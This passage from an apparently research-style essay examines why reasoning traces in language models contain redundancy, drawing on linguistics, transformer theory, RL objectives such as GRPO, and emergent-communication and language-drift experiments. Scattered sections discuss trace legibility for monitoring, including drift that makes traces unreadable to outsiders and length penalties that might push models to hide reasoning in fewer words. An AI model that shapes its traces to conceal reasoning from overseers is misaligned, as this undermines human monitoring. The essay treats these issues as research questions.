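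Futrell and Hahn contrast these languages with Huffman codes, which engineers use to make messages as short as possible on average. A Huffman code gives common meanings short strings, but nothing in its design gives related meanings related strings. Pressure for brevity alone is therefore unlikely to produce anything like human language, which seems to also require a limit on prediction or learning.

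Real languages keep predictive information low. In vocabulary lists from 61 languages, it was lower than in versions with the sounds of each word scrambled, which might turn "fasted" into "sefdat". Keeping predictive information low favours predictability over short distances rather than redundancy in general. A word that repeats something from far back in a text is predictable only to a reader who still remembers it, so the repetition increases predictive information.

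### Spreading information evenly

Besides having limited memory, listeners may also struggle when a single word carries too much information. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers prefer to spread information evenly. Levy and Jaeger (2007), in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, tested this on the optional "that" in English phrases such as "the film (that) you recommended". They found that speakers were more likely to include "that" when the preceding words made a relative clause less predictable.

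Without "that", the word "you" conveys both that a clause is starting and what its first word is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a clause follows "the film" 1 time in 32 (5 bits), and that "you" opens one in eight of these clauses (3 bits). If speakers include "that" half the time, including or omitting it adds 1 bit. The table compares this case with one in which a clause follows half the time (1 bit).

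| | Bits on "that" | Bits on "you" | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected clause, no "that" | – | 9 | 9 |
| Unexpected clause, with "that" | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Expected clause, no "that" | – | 5 | 5 |
| Expected clause, with "that" | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The total information is the same with or without "that", but the extra word lowers the peak information per word. If listeners could comfortably handle 6 bits per word, only the unexpected clause would need "that".

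Whether a lower peak makes a sentence easier depends on how difficulty grows with surprisal. *Human languages order information efficiently* (2015) reports an experiment by Smith and Levy in which reading times rose linearly with surprisal. If that always holds, 9 bits take as long to read in one word as in two, and "that" saves no time. Spreading surprisal evenly helps only if listeners have a limit on how much they can handle at once or if difficulty rises faster than surprisal. If difficulty were the square of surprisal, for example, the unexpected clause would have a difficulty of 81 without "that" and 36 + 9 = 45 with it. Speakers may also say "that" to gain time when the next words are slow to come, which could produce a similar pattern.

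Comparisons between languages also hint at a shared limit. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, studied people reading texts aloud in 17 languages. Some languages pack more information into each syllable than others, but their speakers produce fewer syllables per second, and the average information rates were all near 39 bits per second. At 5 bits per syllable, this rate requires 7.8 syllables per second; at 8 bits, it requires about 4.9. Speakers of languages with more predictable syllables largely make up for the redundancy by talking faster.

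If people everywhere share a limit on speaking or listening, we would expect similar rates like these. But 39 bits per second is an average for reading aloud, not a maximum, and it does not show whether any such limit lies in planning, articulation or comprehension. Coupé and colleagues estimated the information in each syllable using only the syllable before it as context. Listeners who use more context can predict more, so they probably receive less than 39 bits of new information per second.

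### What each function requires

Each of these possible benefits, like protection against noise, depends on certain conditions:

| Function of redundancy | Speaker | Listener | Channel | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Adds cues without knowing which will get lost | Knows the language well enough to restore what is missing | Loses or changes some words | Has learned what the cues mean |
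| Revealing the grammar | Uses both cues consistently | No special requirement | Delivers both cues | Does not yet know the grammar and can notice the extra cue |
| Making names predictable from one another | Needs to distinguish many meanings | Must identify the intended meaning | No special requirement | Meets only part of the language or cannot memorise it all |
| Saving memory | Repeats information close to where it matters | Forgets, or finds distant information hard to use | Delivers words in order, with little chance to go back | Has learned which words predict which |
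| Lowering peaks | Can add an optional word before a surprising one | Has a ceiling per word, or finds high peaks disproportionately hard | Delivers information over time | Has learned what the optional word signals |

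## Theory: which functions carry over to a transformer

Redundancy helps people because they mishear, forget and have to learn their language from a sample of it. A transformer reading its own trace shares only some of these weaknesses.

### A language without listeners

In a January 2026 essay, Andresen argues from the history of English that little will keep traces from changing. The essay describes two pressures that change languages. First, speakers save effort. Old English had more than a dozen forms of "the", but speakers mumbled the unstressed endings that marked case, and most case distinctions had vanished by the early 1300s. Second, people's needs change. The Old English word *gesælig* meant something like "blessed", and became "silly" as its meaning moved through "innocent" and "pitiable" to "foolish".

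Andresen argues that listeners slow these changes because a change that makes speech incomprehensible does not last. When English case endings faded and it became harder to tell who did what to whom, speakers compensated with a fixed word order. A reasoning trace has no listeners who must understand it. Whether a person can follow it does not affect whether the answer is right, and every token takes time and money. Andresen concludes that traces will tend to drift, and that training could change them much faster than speakers changed English.

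But the model reads its own trace in later forward passes, and how well it understands the trace affects the reward. If an ambiguous abbreviation misleads the model, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and training makes the abbreviation rarer. This pressure preserves only the clarity that the model needs. The same weights write and read the trace, so an update that changes how the model uses a word can also change how it reads that word. The model's words could therefore slowly change meaning for outsiders without ever confusing the model, whereas a person who gives a word a new meaning has to deal with listeners who know only the old one. Participants in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on odd-looking traces, treat this semantic drift as a separate problem from compression, because a word that has drifted need not be any more efficient.

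### Slips in the reasoning

Nothing garbles a trace between one pass and the next. A token is a number that identifies an entry in the vocabulary, and the software transmits that number unchanged, so the "to" in "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" cannot get lost. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on whether models will stop reasoning in text, mentions the idea that discrete units of language are more reliable and easier to correct than continuous thoughts. That would be a reason to write tokens, but it doesn't explain why the tokens should repeat each other.

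Errors arise earlier, when the model generates a token. A pass may give the wrong token the highest probability, which is a reasoning error. Or it may give the right token a probability of 99 percent, but the software samples at random and may still pick another. Later passes then receive the wrong token uncorrupted.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, 100 times, and a model has to give the final order. It writes down the order after every swap and gets 1 percent of these steps wrong. If the errors are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong, the model succeeds with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If it also checks every step and corrects nine in ten errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.1 percent and the probability of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

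These checks are redundancy of content. Redundancy of form helps much less with such errors. The model could write "After swap 17, the order of the cups is B, D, A, E, C" or just "17 BDAEC". If it has put D and A in the wrong order, both versions contain the same error, and the extra words don't help to detect it. They could help with a few sampling errors. For example, if the software samples a singular noun when the model gave the plural a higher probability, the verb may still show the right number. But most such errors do not change the answer to a problem.

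The figure of 90 percent assumes a check is independent of the step it checks. A model that has misunderstood the rules will probably misunderstand them again. If half the slips are of this kind and checks catch none of them, the error rate per step is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 percent, and the model succeeds only 58 percent of the time. Checks that use a different method should therefore help more than repeating the same one.

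### Looking back instead of remembering

Human listeners lose much of what they hear, so a speaker can help them by repeating it. A transformer can look back at every earlier position in its context, so it doesn't need repetition to store a fact, but repetition may still help it retrieve one. By swap 80, the trace of the cup problem contains 80 similar strings of letters, and the model has to find the latest one. Proofs that transformers can do such lookups reliably often assume an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), for example, assumes that each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions that match best and ignores the rest. Real attention gives every position at least a little weight. Restating a fact near where the model uses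 it could therefore make an error less likely, but this too is redundancy of content.

### A forward pass for every token

Each token also gives a model another run of the network, which words do not give a human listener. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do between one token and the next. They break the network down into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For example, adding four numbers counts as two steps, because two additions can happen at once and a third combines their results. The count is an upper bound, because a shorter chain might compute the same thing. It is 4,490 operations for the 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27B version.

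This changes what compressing a trace would mean. A 1,000-token trace might have 600 tokens that are easy to predict and carry 0.1 bits each, and 400 that carry 2 bits each, for a total of 600 × 0.1 + 400 × 2 = 860 bits. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows up to log2(131,072) = 17 bits per token, so an ideal code could fit the 860 bits into 51 tokens. The original trace averages 0.86 bits per token, so by Shannon's formula it is 1 − 0.86/17, or about 95 percent, redundant.

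But a model that wrote 51 tokens would have only about a twentieth of the serial steps. With Gemma 3 1B, the longest possible chain of operations would shrink from about 4.5 million to 230,000. The ideal code would also leave out intermediate orders of the cups that the model needs. Each new order follows from the last order and the swap, so a code designed only for brevity would omit it. But the next step depends on it, as with the predictable 8 in the trace about pens. A predictor that could fill in all 100 orders without seeing any of them would not need a trace.

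Every token gives the model another pass, but not all tokens are equally useful. Words such as "of the" add passes without recording any progress on the problem.

### Theorems about written steps

Theorists have studied this difference by asking which problems a transformer can solve as its input grows but its number of layers stays fixed. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without written steps within the class TC0. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count inputs and the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length. Such circuits can perform many operations in parallel but very few in sequence.

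Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what written steps add for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer with memory proportional to log n can solve |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

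A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed number of states. The cup problem is an example with 120 states, one for each order of the five cups. The proof for the lower rows shows that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that it would help solve.

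Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. To answer immediately, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it can write out the working, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the problem. The working looks like this:

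(2 + 3) × (4 − 1) = 5 × (4 − 1) = 5 × 3 = 15

Each step does one operation and copies the rest. The repeated "(4 − 1)" is redundancy of content, and it keeps everything the next step needs in one place. The working contains no words, so it has no redundancy of form. In experiments on these tasks and two others, models that had to answer immediately mostly scored below 60 percent, while models trained on step-by-step solutions learned to solve the problems.

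Extra tokens that record no results add much less. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. As *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) puts it, blank tokens allow "wider" parallel computation, whereas a chain of thought allows deeper sequential computation. Still, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports problems that transformers learned to solve only with filler tokens. A function word in a trace is probably closer to filler than to a written result, because it allows more parallel computation but passes almost nothing new back to the lowest layers.

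The impossibility results depend on widely believed conjectures that certain classes of problems differ. The constructions show that suitable weights exist in simplified networks, but not that training will find them. Both kinds of result describe what happens as problems grow without bound, so they do not determine how many tokens a particular model needs for 100 swaps. A model with many layers might combine several swaps in one pass and write down only every fifth order.

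The need for written steps also depends on the architecture. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that this adds sequential depth, while padding adds only workspace. Enough looping could replace many written steps, but so far depth seems to have changed only modestly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

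### Starting from human text

Children find some grammars easier to learn when a second cue repeats the first. A model gains little from this redundancy during reinforcement learning, because it already learned the grammar in pretraining. Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning starts from the way the model already writes.

Moving far from that starting point is difficult. Sheffield and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning, gradients do not pass through the sampled tokens. The update makes a token more or less likely based on how the whole response turned out, without calculating which slightly different token would have been more useful to later passes. To adopt a new code, a model must therefore write a piece of it by chance, and later passes must already be able to use it well enough to reach the right answer. This favours small changes to existing language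 over a new one. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also describes natural language as a fairly strong local optimum, partly because models have to produce ordinary text for users anyway.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds more generally that when many solutions to a new task are equally good, reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find one close to the original model. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(o)/π_ref(o)) over the new model's responses o, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and original models give to a response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this tendency to the model learning from its own samples. But a model that stays close to the original can still change in ways the reward favours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think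 that reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, and warn that this could change if developers scale up reasoning training.

A trace that looks compressed may reflect human writing habits more than optimization. *The unintelligibility is ours* concludes that DeepSeek-V3.2, a model trained with a length penalty, is imitating the way people write notes when it uses shorthand in its traces. In puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 with the full words. A single passage can't establish how often shorthand fails to save tokens, but it suggests that the model had not learned an efficient code. Imitating notes could still make traces harder to read.

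The starting point can also shift from one generation of models to the next, because developers often use reasoning traces from an earlier model to midtrain a new one. This creates a chain of learners, as in the iterated learning experiments. A participant in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that midtraining largely sets the style of a trace, and that strange habits in one generation will probably reappear in the next. Developers can remove habits that harm the reasoning by keeping only traces with correct answers. Habits that merely confuse human readers would remain, unless developers also select for legibility.

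### What the reward does to a redundant token

The pressures on a trace fit into one formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a KL penalty. Adding a length penalty gives

J = E[R(q, o)] − λ E[|o|] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here q is the question, o is the response, and |o| is the number of tokens in the response. R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

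If a passage of k tokens raises the probability of a correct answer by Δ, keeping it changes J by Δ − λk, ignoring the KL penalty. A useless passage has Δ = 0, so keeping it has no effect on J when λ is 0. When λ is 0.0001, λk is 0.02 for a passage of 200 tokens, so keeping it increases J only if it adds more than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

The same calculation shows when checks are worthwhile. Suppose each check in the cup problem takes 15 tokens, so that 100 checks add a length penalty of 0.15, equivalent to 15 percentage points of success. For the model that gets 1 percent of steps wrong, checks raise the probability of success from 37 to 90 percent, which far outweighs the penalty. A better model that gets only one step in 10,000 wrong succeeds 99.0 percent of the time without checks and 99.9 percent with them. Its gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the same penalty, so it should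 stop checking every step.

Redundancy of form is less useful for its length, but a KL penalty can preserve it. Suppose the reference model leaves out a particular "the" 5 percent of the time, and leaving it out affects nothing else. The policy that maximizes J multiplies the odds of omission by e^(λ/β). With λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.001, the factor is about 1.1, and the omission rate rises only to 5.5 percent. With β = 0.00001, the factor is about 22,000, and the word almost always disappears. Many developers use no KL penalty. As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty is usually meant to keep a model from straying into outputs where a learned reward model is inaccurate, and an automatic check of the answer does not have that problem. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation.

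Even then, a single unneeded "the" may persist through much of training, because its penalty of 0.0001 is tiny compared with the random variation in a reward of 0 or 1. If half of all responses are correct, it takes about 50 million responses with the word, and as many without it, before the difference in average reward is as large as its standard error. A general habit of dropping 300 such words raises the reward by 0.03 per response, which takes only about 560 responses of each kind to detect at the same level. A length penalty should therefore change a model's overall style well before it determines which individual words remain.

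Training can change how a model writes even without a length penalty. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a choice between two equally rewarded options and one worse option. Each update changes an option's score in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose a model writes correct answers in full sentences 60 percent of the time, correct answers in clipped notes 10 percent of the time, and wrong answers 30 percent of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.7. With a step size of 1, the score for full sentences rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the score for notes by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 6 to 6 × e^0.15, or about 7, although both earn the same reward.

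In this model, whichever style is more common at the start becomes more dominant, which would help preserve ordinary prose. When two styles start equally common, the outcome depends on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with different styles dominant, and outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps. The simulation treats each style as a single choice, whereas a real model generates thousands of tokens using the same weights. Geodesic does not present the simulation as proof of what happens in language models.

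### Equal credit for every token

Training can also add words that do no work, because every token in a response gets the same credit. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use, the credit for response i is its advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

With three correct responses out of eight to the same question, as in the earlier example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1.29, and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.77. Suppose the phrase "let me think about this carefully" appears in two of the correct responses and one of the incorrect ones. Ignoring any adjustment for length, the advantages for each of its tokens add up to 2 × 1.29 − 0.77 = +1.81, so the update makes the phrase more likely even if it had no influence on any answer.

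Over enough samples, the gains and losses in a useless phrase's probability would cancel out. But training uses a limited number of samples, so a phrase that happens to be reinforced early can persist. Without a length penalty, the objective does not push the model to drop it. Such leftovers are called vestigial tokens, or spandrels, and *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* lists them among the possible causes of unreadable passages.

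Tokens can also start out useful and later become vestigial. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, a trace that mentions nationality can steer the model to the rewarded answer. Later, the model may be able to apply the rule in a single pass, but it keeps writing a trace. To test this, Andy Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. Its answers matched the rule 99.5 percent of the time with a trace, 73.6 percent without one, and 81.3 percent when the prompt also no longer asked for reasoning.

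The essay's conclusion that the trace is vestigial, and that the drop comes from the unfamiliar format, may be too strong. If guessing would match the rule half the time, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when it had to answer immediately, so some of the trace may still have helped the model answer. A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* suggests that tokens with no part in the reasoning can still become useful to the model, and expects that removing them would lower performance a little. The commenter also notes that this is hard to separate from the effect of showing a model text it would not normally write.

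*Vestigial reasoning in RL* says a length penalty would probably remove most vestigial tokens, but advises against one because it could encourage models to hide reasoning in fewer words. Developers may also penalize length unintentionally. If a trace reaches the length limit before it gives an answer, the reward is 0, which could teach a model to leave out small words even when the formula has λ = 0.

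GRPO has a further quirk that affects length. It averages over the tokens in each response, which divides the advantage by the response's length. In the example with three correct responses, the share per token is:

| | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +0.0026 | +0.0006 |
| Incorrect response | −0.0015 | −0.0004 |

The update favours short responses among correct ones, but it penalizes each token of an incorrect response less if the response is long, so the model learns to write longer incorrect responses. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older method.

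They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a version they call Dr. GRPO, which omits the divisions by length and by standard deviation. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect responses much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Some of the extra length that developers had taken for more careful reasoning therefore came from the GRPO formula.

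The size of this effect depends on the method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, where correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a related method. *RL in Name Only* (2025) finds that including incorrect responses in training makes outputs longer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that another method, DAPO, gives every token the same weight regardless of response length. A trace that grows during training may thus contain more useful checks, more leftovers or both, and we cannot tell which from its length alone.

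### Predictions for form and content

If this account is right, redundancy of form should behave as follows:

- Without a length penalty, function words, endings and spaces stay near their starting level. Any changes differ in direction between training runs. A consistent decline across many runs would support Andresen's argument instead.
- With a length penalty, they become rarer and accuracy hardly changes. A strong KL penalty slows or prevents this.
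- Deleting them from a finished trace costs little accuracy on average. The losses are concentrated in sentences where a small word, such as "not", settles the meaning.
- A model that learns from clipped traces in midtraining writes clipped traces itself, even if its own reinforcement learning has no length penalty.

Redundancy of content should behave differently:

- Without a length penalty, checks become more common on problems with many dependent steps, where slips accumulate. If padding in wrong answers comes from GRPO's division by length, it shrinks when developers remove that division.
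- With a length penalty, the checks that disappear are mainly those that add less accuracy than they cost, so more of them survive on hard problems than on easy ones.
- Deleting checks before the model has finished reasoning lowers accuracy more than deleting the same number of function words. The gap widens as the number of dependent steps increases.
- Under the same length penalty, models that make fewer slips write fewer checks on the same problems.

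## Simulations: neural agents that develop or change a language

The effects of length penalties and noise are easier to isolate in small networks than in released models, because experimenters set the penalty for each symbol and the rate at which symbols are lost. In some simulations, networks start without a language and develop a code when trained with rewards. In others, they start with English, and training for a task changes it.

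### Long strings for common objects

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969. In the neural version, a sender network sees an object and emits a string of symbols. A receiver network sees only the string and tries to identify the object, and both networks earn a reward if it succeeds. The symbols mean nothing at first. If the sender happens to emit "qf" for a dog and the receiver guesses "dog", training makes both choices more likely, and a shared code gradually develops. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, describes how this game shaped the field.

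*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) used a version with 1,000 objects. As with words in a language, a few were very common and most were rare. In one setting, the sender had 39 symbols and an end marker, and a string could have up to 30 symbols, counting the marker. Three would have been enough to give every object its own string, because one string is the marker alone, 39 have one symbol before it, and 1,521 have two.

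In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. The networks instead used their longest strings for the most frequent objects, and nearly all their strings were close to the maximum length.

To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training. Untrained senders showed no bias toward long strings. But untrained receivers' responses differed more across the long strings that trained senders produced than across human words or the shortest possible code, so the long strings were easier to tell apart. Since nothing penalised the sender for extra symbols, training favoured long strings. Chaabouni and colleagues say that people also prefer longer messages in experiments where length takes no extra effort.

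When the experimenters added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol, strings became much shorter and the most frequent objects got the shortest ones. However, fewer runs succeeded as the penalty increased, and with a large enough penalty the networks never learned to communicate.

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested the long strings by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. It changed for only 11 percent of symbols, or about three per string, nearly all at the end. Most of the other symbols were probably padding. Replacing a symbol that had a backup copy elsewhere would also leave the answer unchanged, but the symbols that mattered had no backup, since changing any one of them changed the answer. This fits the finding in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) that such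 codes carry little more information about the sender's input than the task requires.

Rita and colleagues then changed both networks. The sender paid a cost per symbol of accuracy^45 / 10, which is about 0.0009 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.064 at 99 percent, so it could explore long strings before the cost became noticeable. The receiver had to guess after every symbol, and its loss averaged over all the guesses, which rewarded strings that allowed a correct guess early. The result was about as short as human words:

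| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networks (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 29.4 |
| With a constant length penalty (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 7.2 |
| With a growing length cost and early guessing (Rita and colleagues) | 3.8 |
| Words in four human languages | 3.6 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

Neither change alone was enough. With early guessing but no length penalty, frequent objects got shorter strings, but the average stayed around 20 symbols. With the length penalty but an ordinary receiver, strings stayed long. The useful symbols were at the end, so shortening a string cut them off, accuracy fell, and the penalty almost disappeared. The constant penalty had worked with an ordinary receiver, so early guessing is not always necessary. But in both studies, codes came close to human brevity only when length was explicitly penalized.

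For reasoning traces, this supports the argument that training without a length penalty does not push a model to drop useless tokens. In these games, training even added them. A more recent model complicates the idea that efficiency always needs an explicit cost. Wechsler, Shearer and Erk (2025), in *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning*, simulate speakers who watch a cat walking in grass and can mention either the cat or the grass. A speaker forms a two-word phrase with a probability that depends on how often earlier phrases expressed the same message:

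p = c_1 / (c_1 + c_2 + α)

Here c_1 counts earlier phrases with this message, c_2 counts earlier phrases with the other message, and α slows early learning. If 6 earlier phrases were about the cat and 2 were about the grass, and α is 0, a speaker who wants to mention the cat uses a phrase with probability 6/8. Using it raises the count to 7 and makes the next such phrase more likely. Wechsler and colleagues show that grammar rules, including efficient ones, can develop from this process even though the formula does not penalize length. But their speakers start with a few ready-made words, so the model explains how rules become fixed rather than why strings are short.

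### Redundancy in noisy channels

If redundancy protects against noise, it should appear when the channel loses symbols. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, had a sender describe a photograph in exactly ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. In the noisy version of the game, each symbol had a fixed chance of turning into a blank on the way to the receiver. The sender never found out which symbols were lost, only whether the receiver chose the right photograph. The table shows how often the receiver did so among 4,096 candidates:

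| | Tested without noise | Tested with a 50% chance of losing each symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 97% | 6% |
| Trained with a 50% chance of losing each symbol | 97% | 68% |

With five symbols hidden, the networks trained with noise did about as well as those trained without it did with one hidden. Both pairs used ten symbols, so the difference came from how they spread the information across them. Ten symbols can carry about 43 bits (10 × log2(20)), and choosing among 4,096 photographs takes only 12. The networks trained without noise did not use the spare capacity to protect the message, even though doing so would have required no extra symbols, so a long message is not necessarily robust.

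Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication*, found redundancy with more realistic noise. Their sender described objects with up to eight vowels, which a speech synthesizer turned into sound, and they added background noise and room echo. Networks trained this way repeated pairs of vowels 2.7 times per message, compared with 1.6 times for networks trained on symbols without sound. In an unfamiliar meeting room with background noise, the networks trained with sound conveyed 73 percent of the object's attributes correctly, compared with 67 percent for those trained without it. Over a perfect channel, they did slightly worse (95.0 percent compared with 99.8 percent). The sender repeated fewer vowels when the receiver could learn to recognise the sounds better instead of relying on a fixed speech recogniser.

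These experiments offer little support for redundancy of form in a reasoning trace, because the trace reaches the next pass intact. In the photograph game, the closest equivalent of a reasoning slip is a distorted image. Vital and colleagues tested this by distorting the images that both networks saw. When no symbols were lost, networks trained with channel noise and those trained without it both picked the right photograph out of 1,024 about 70 percent of the time. The redundancy that protected against lost symbols gave no advantage against errors in what the sender was describing.

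### When training changes English

Networks that start with human language can lose it when they are rewarded only for how well they do a task, which researchers call language drift. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided books, hats and balls. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network to negotiate better deals with another network. When both networks learned at the same time, their messages diverged from human language.

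Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the partner as trained on human dialogues, and gave the network one update on human dialogues after every four updates for reward. The network's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so human messages became about 0.1 bits per token harder to predict. They note that some of this increase may reflect different bargaining rather than worse English.

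In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift more directly. One network translated French captions into English, and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded the first network only when its English helped the second one produce the correct German. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

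| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn from the task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Most of the improvement in German required no change to the English. Letting the English drift added about 2 points, but keeping it close to ordinary English added more. The reward for likely English came from a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. By itself, such a reward can favour fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of "democracy is a political system" as a message about two elephants and a lion. The second reward, which used a network that matches captions to pictures, helped preserve the meaning.

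As in the signalling games, length was not penalized at first, and the English messages became extremely long because the network repeated the same token. Lee and colleagues had to limit each message to the length of the French original, so the scores in the table were obtained with one restriction on drift already in place.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of drift. In structural drift, "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?", which is a loss of redundancy of form. In semantic drift, words change meaning; one network, for example, used "an old teaching" for "an old man". Lu and colleagues measured structural drift by how improbable the English was under a language model, and semantic drift by whether another network could use the English to pick the right picture out of 20. In their version of the translation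 game, both measures got worse together. The drifted English lost grammatical structure, but it also repeated words and full stops and contained invented words such as "acacgame", so it did not resemble efficient notes.

Lu and colleagues' remedy for language drift borrows from experiments in which people pass a language from learner to learner. A copy of the network, the teacher, trains briefly for the task reward and then translates a set of captions. The original network, the student, learns from these translations for a limited number of steps and becomes the starting point for the next round. The student picks up regular habits more easily than odd ones, so it does not learn much of the drift. This method raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score, whereas ordinary training raised German by 11.3 points and lowered English by 10.2. When they stopped the rounds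 and returned to ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate again.

Mixing in human text, as Lewis and colleagues had done, also prevented drift, but giving that text more weight lowered the German score. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, by Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), reports that the mixing method can collapse late in training, while networks trained with the student-teacher method assign human text a lower probability. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

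The student-teacher method resembles midtraining. If the teacher trains too long for reward, it drifts before the student learns from it, and a student that copies the teacher too thoroughly copies the drift as well. Midtraining could therefore remove strange habits from traces or pass them on.

### Drift in current language models

The older experiments used small recurrent networks, but Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, extend the question to transformers that write reasoning traces. They define the drift of a model π as

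LD(π) = E[KL(P_HL ‖ π)]

where P_HL is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, and the average runs over prompts. Drift is large when the model rarely writes what people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on a fixed set of examples limits drift, because the model has to stay close to those examples. Training that rewards only correct answers sets no limit, since a trace can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. This proves that unlimited drift is possible, not that training will produce it.

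They also prove that limiting drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and conclude that developers may be unable to make traces easier to monitor without losing performance. The theorem is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems, because their definition of drift includes changes to the answers. Suppose a model writes traces exactly as people do, and people reach the right answer 90 percent of the time whatever trace they write. If the model's error rate falls from 1 percent to one in a million, its drift rises from 0.2 to 1.5 bits, although its traces are as legible as before.

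Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, but argue that it still counts as drift. They reason that a model that writes human-like traces but correctly answers problems people usually get wrong must be using the words differently. Their argument is plausible for such problems, but it does not show that better reasoning must be hard to read. The translation experiments also show that restricting drift can improve performance in practice, when training is still far from the highest possible reward.

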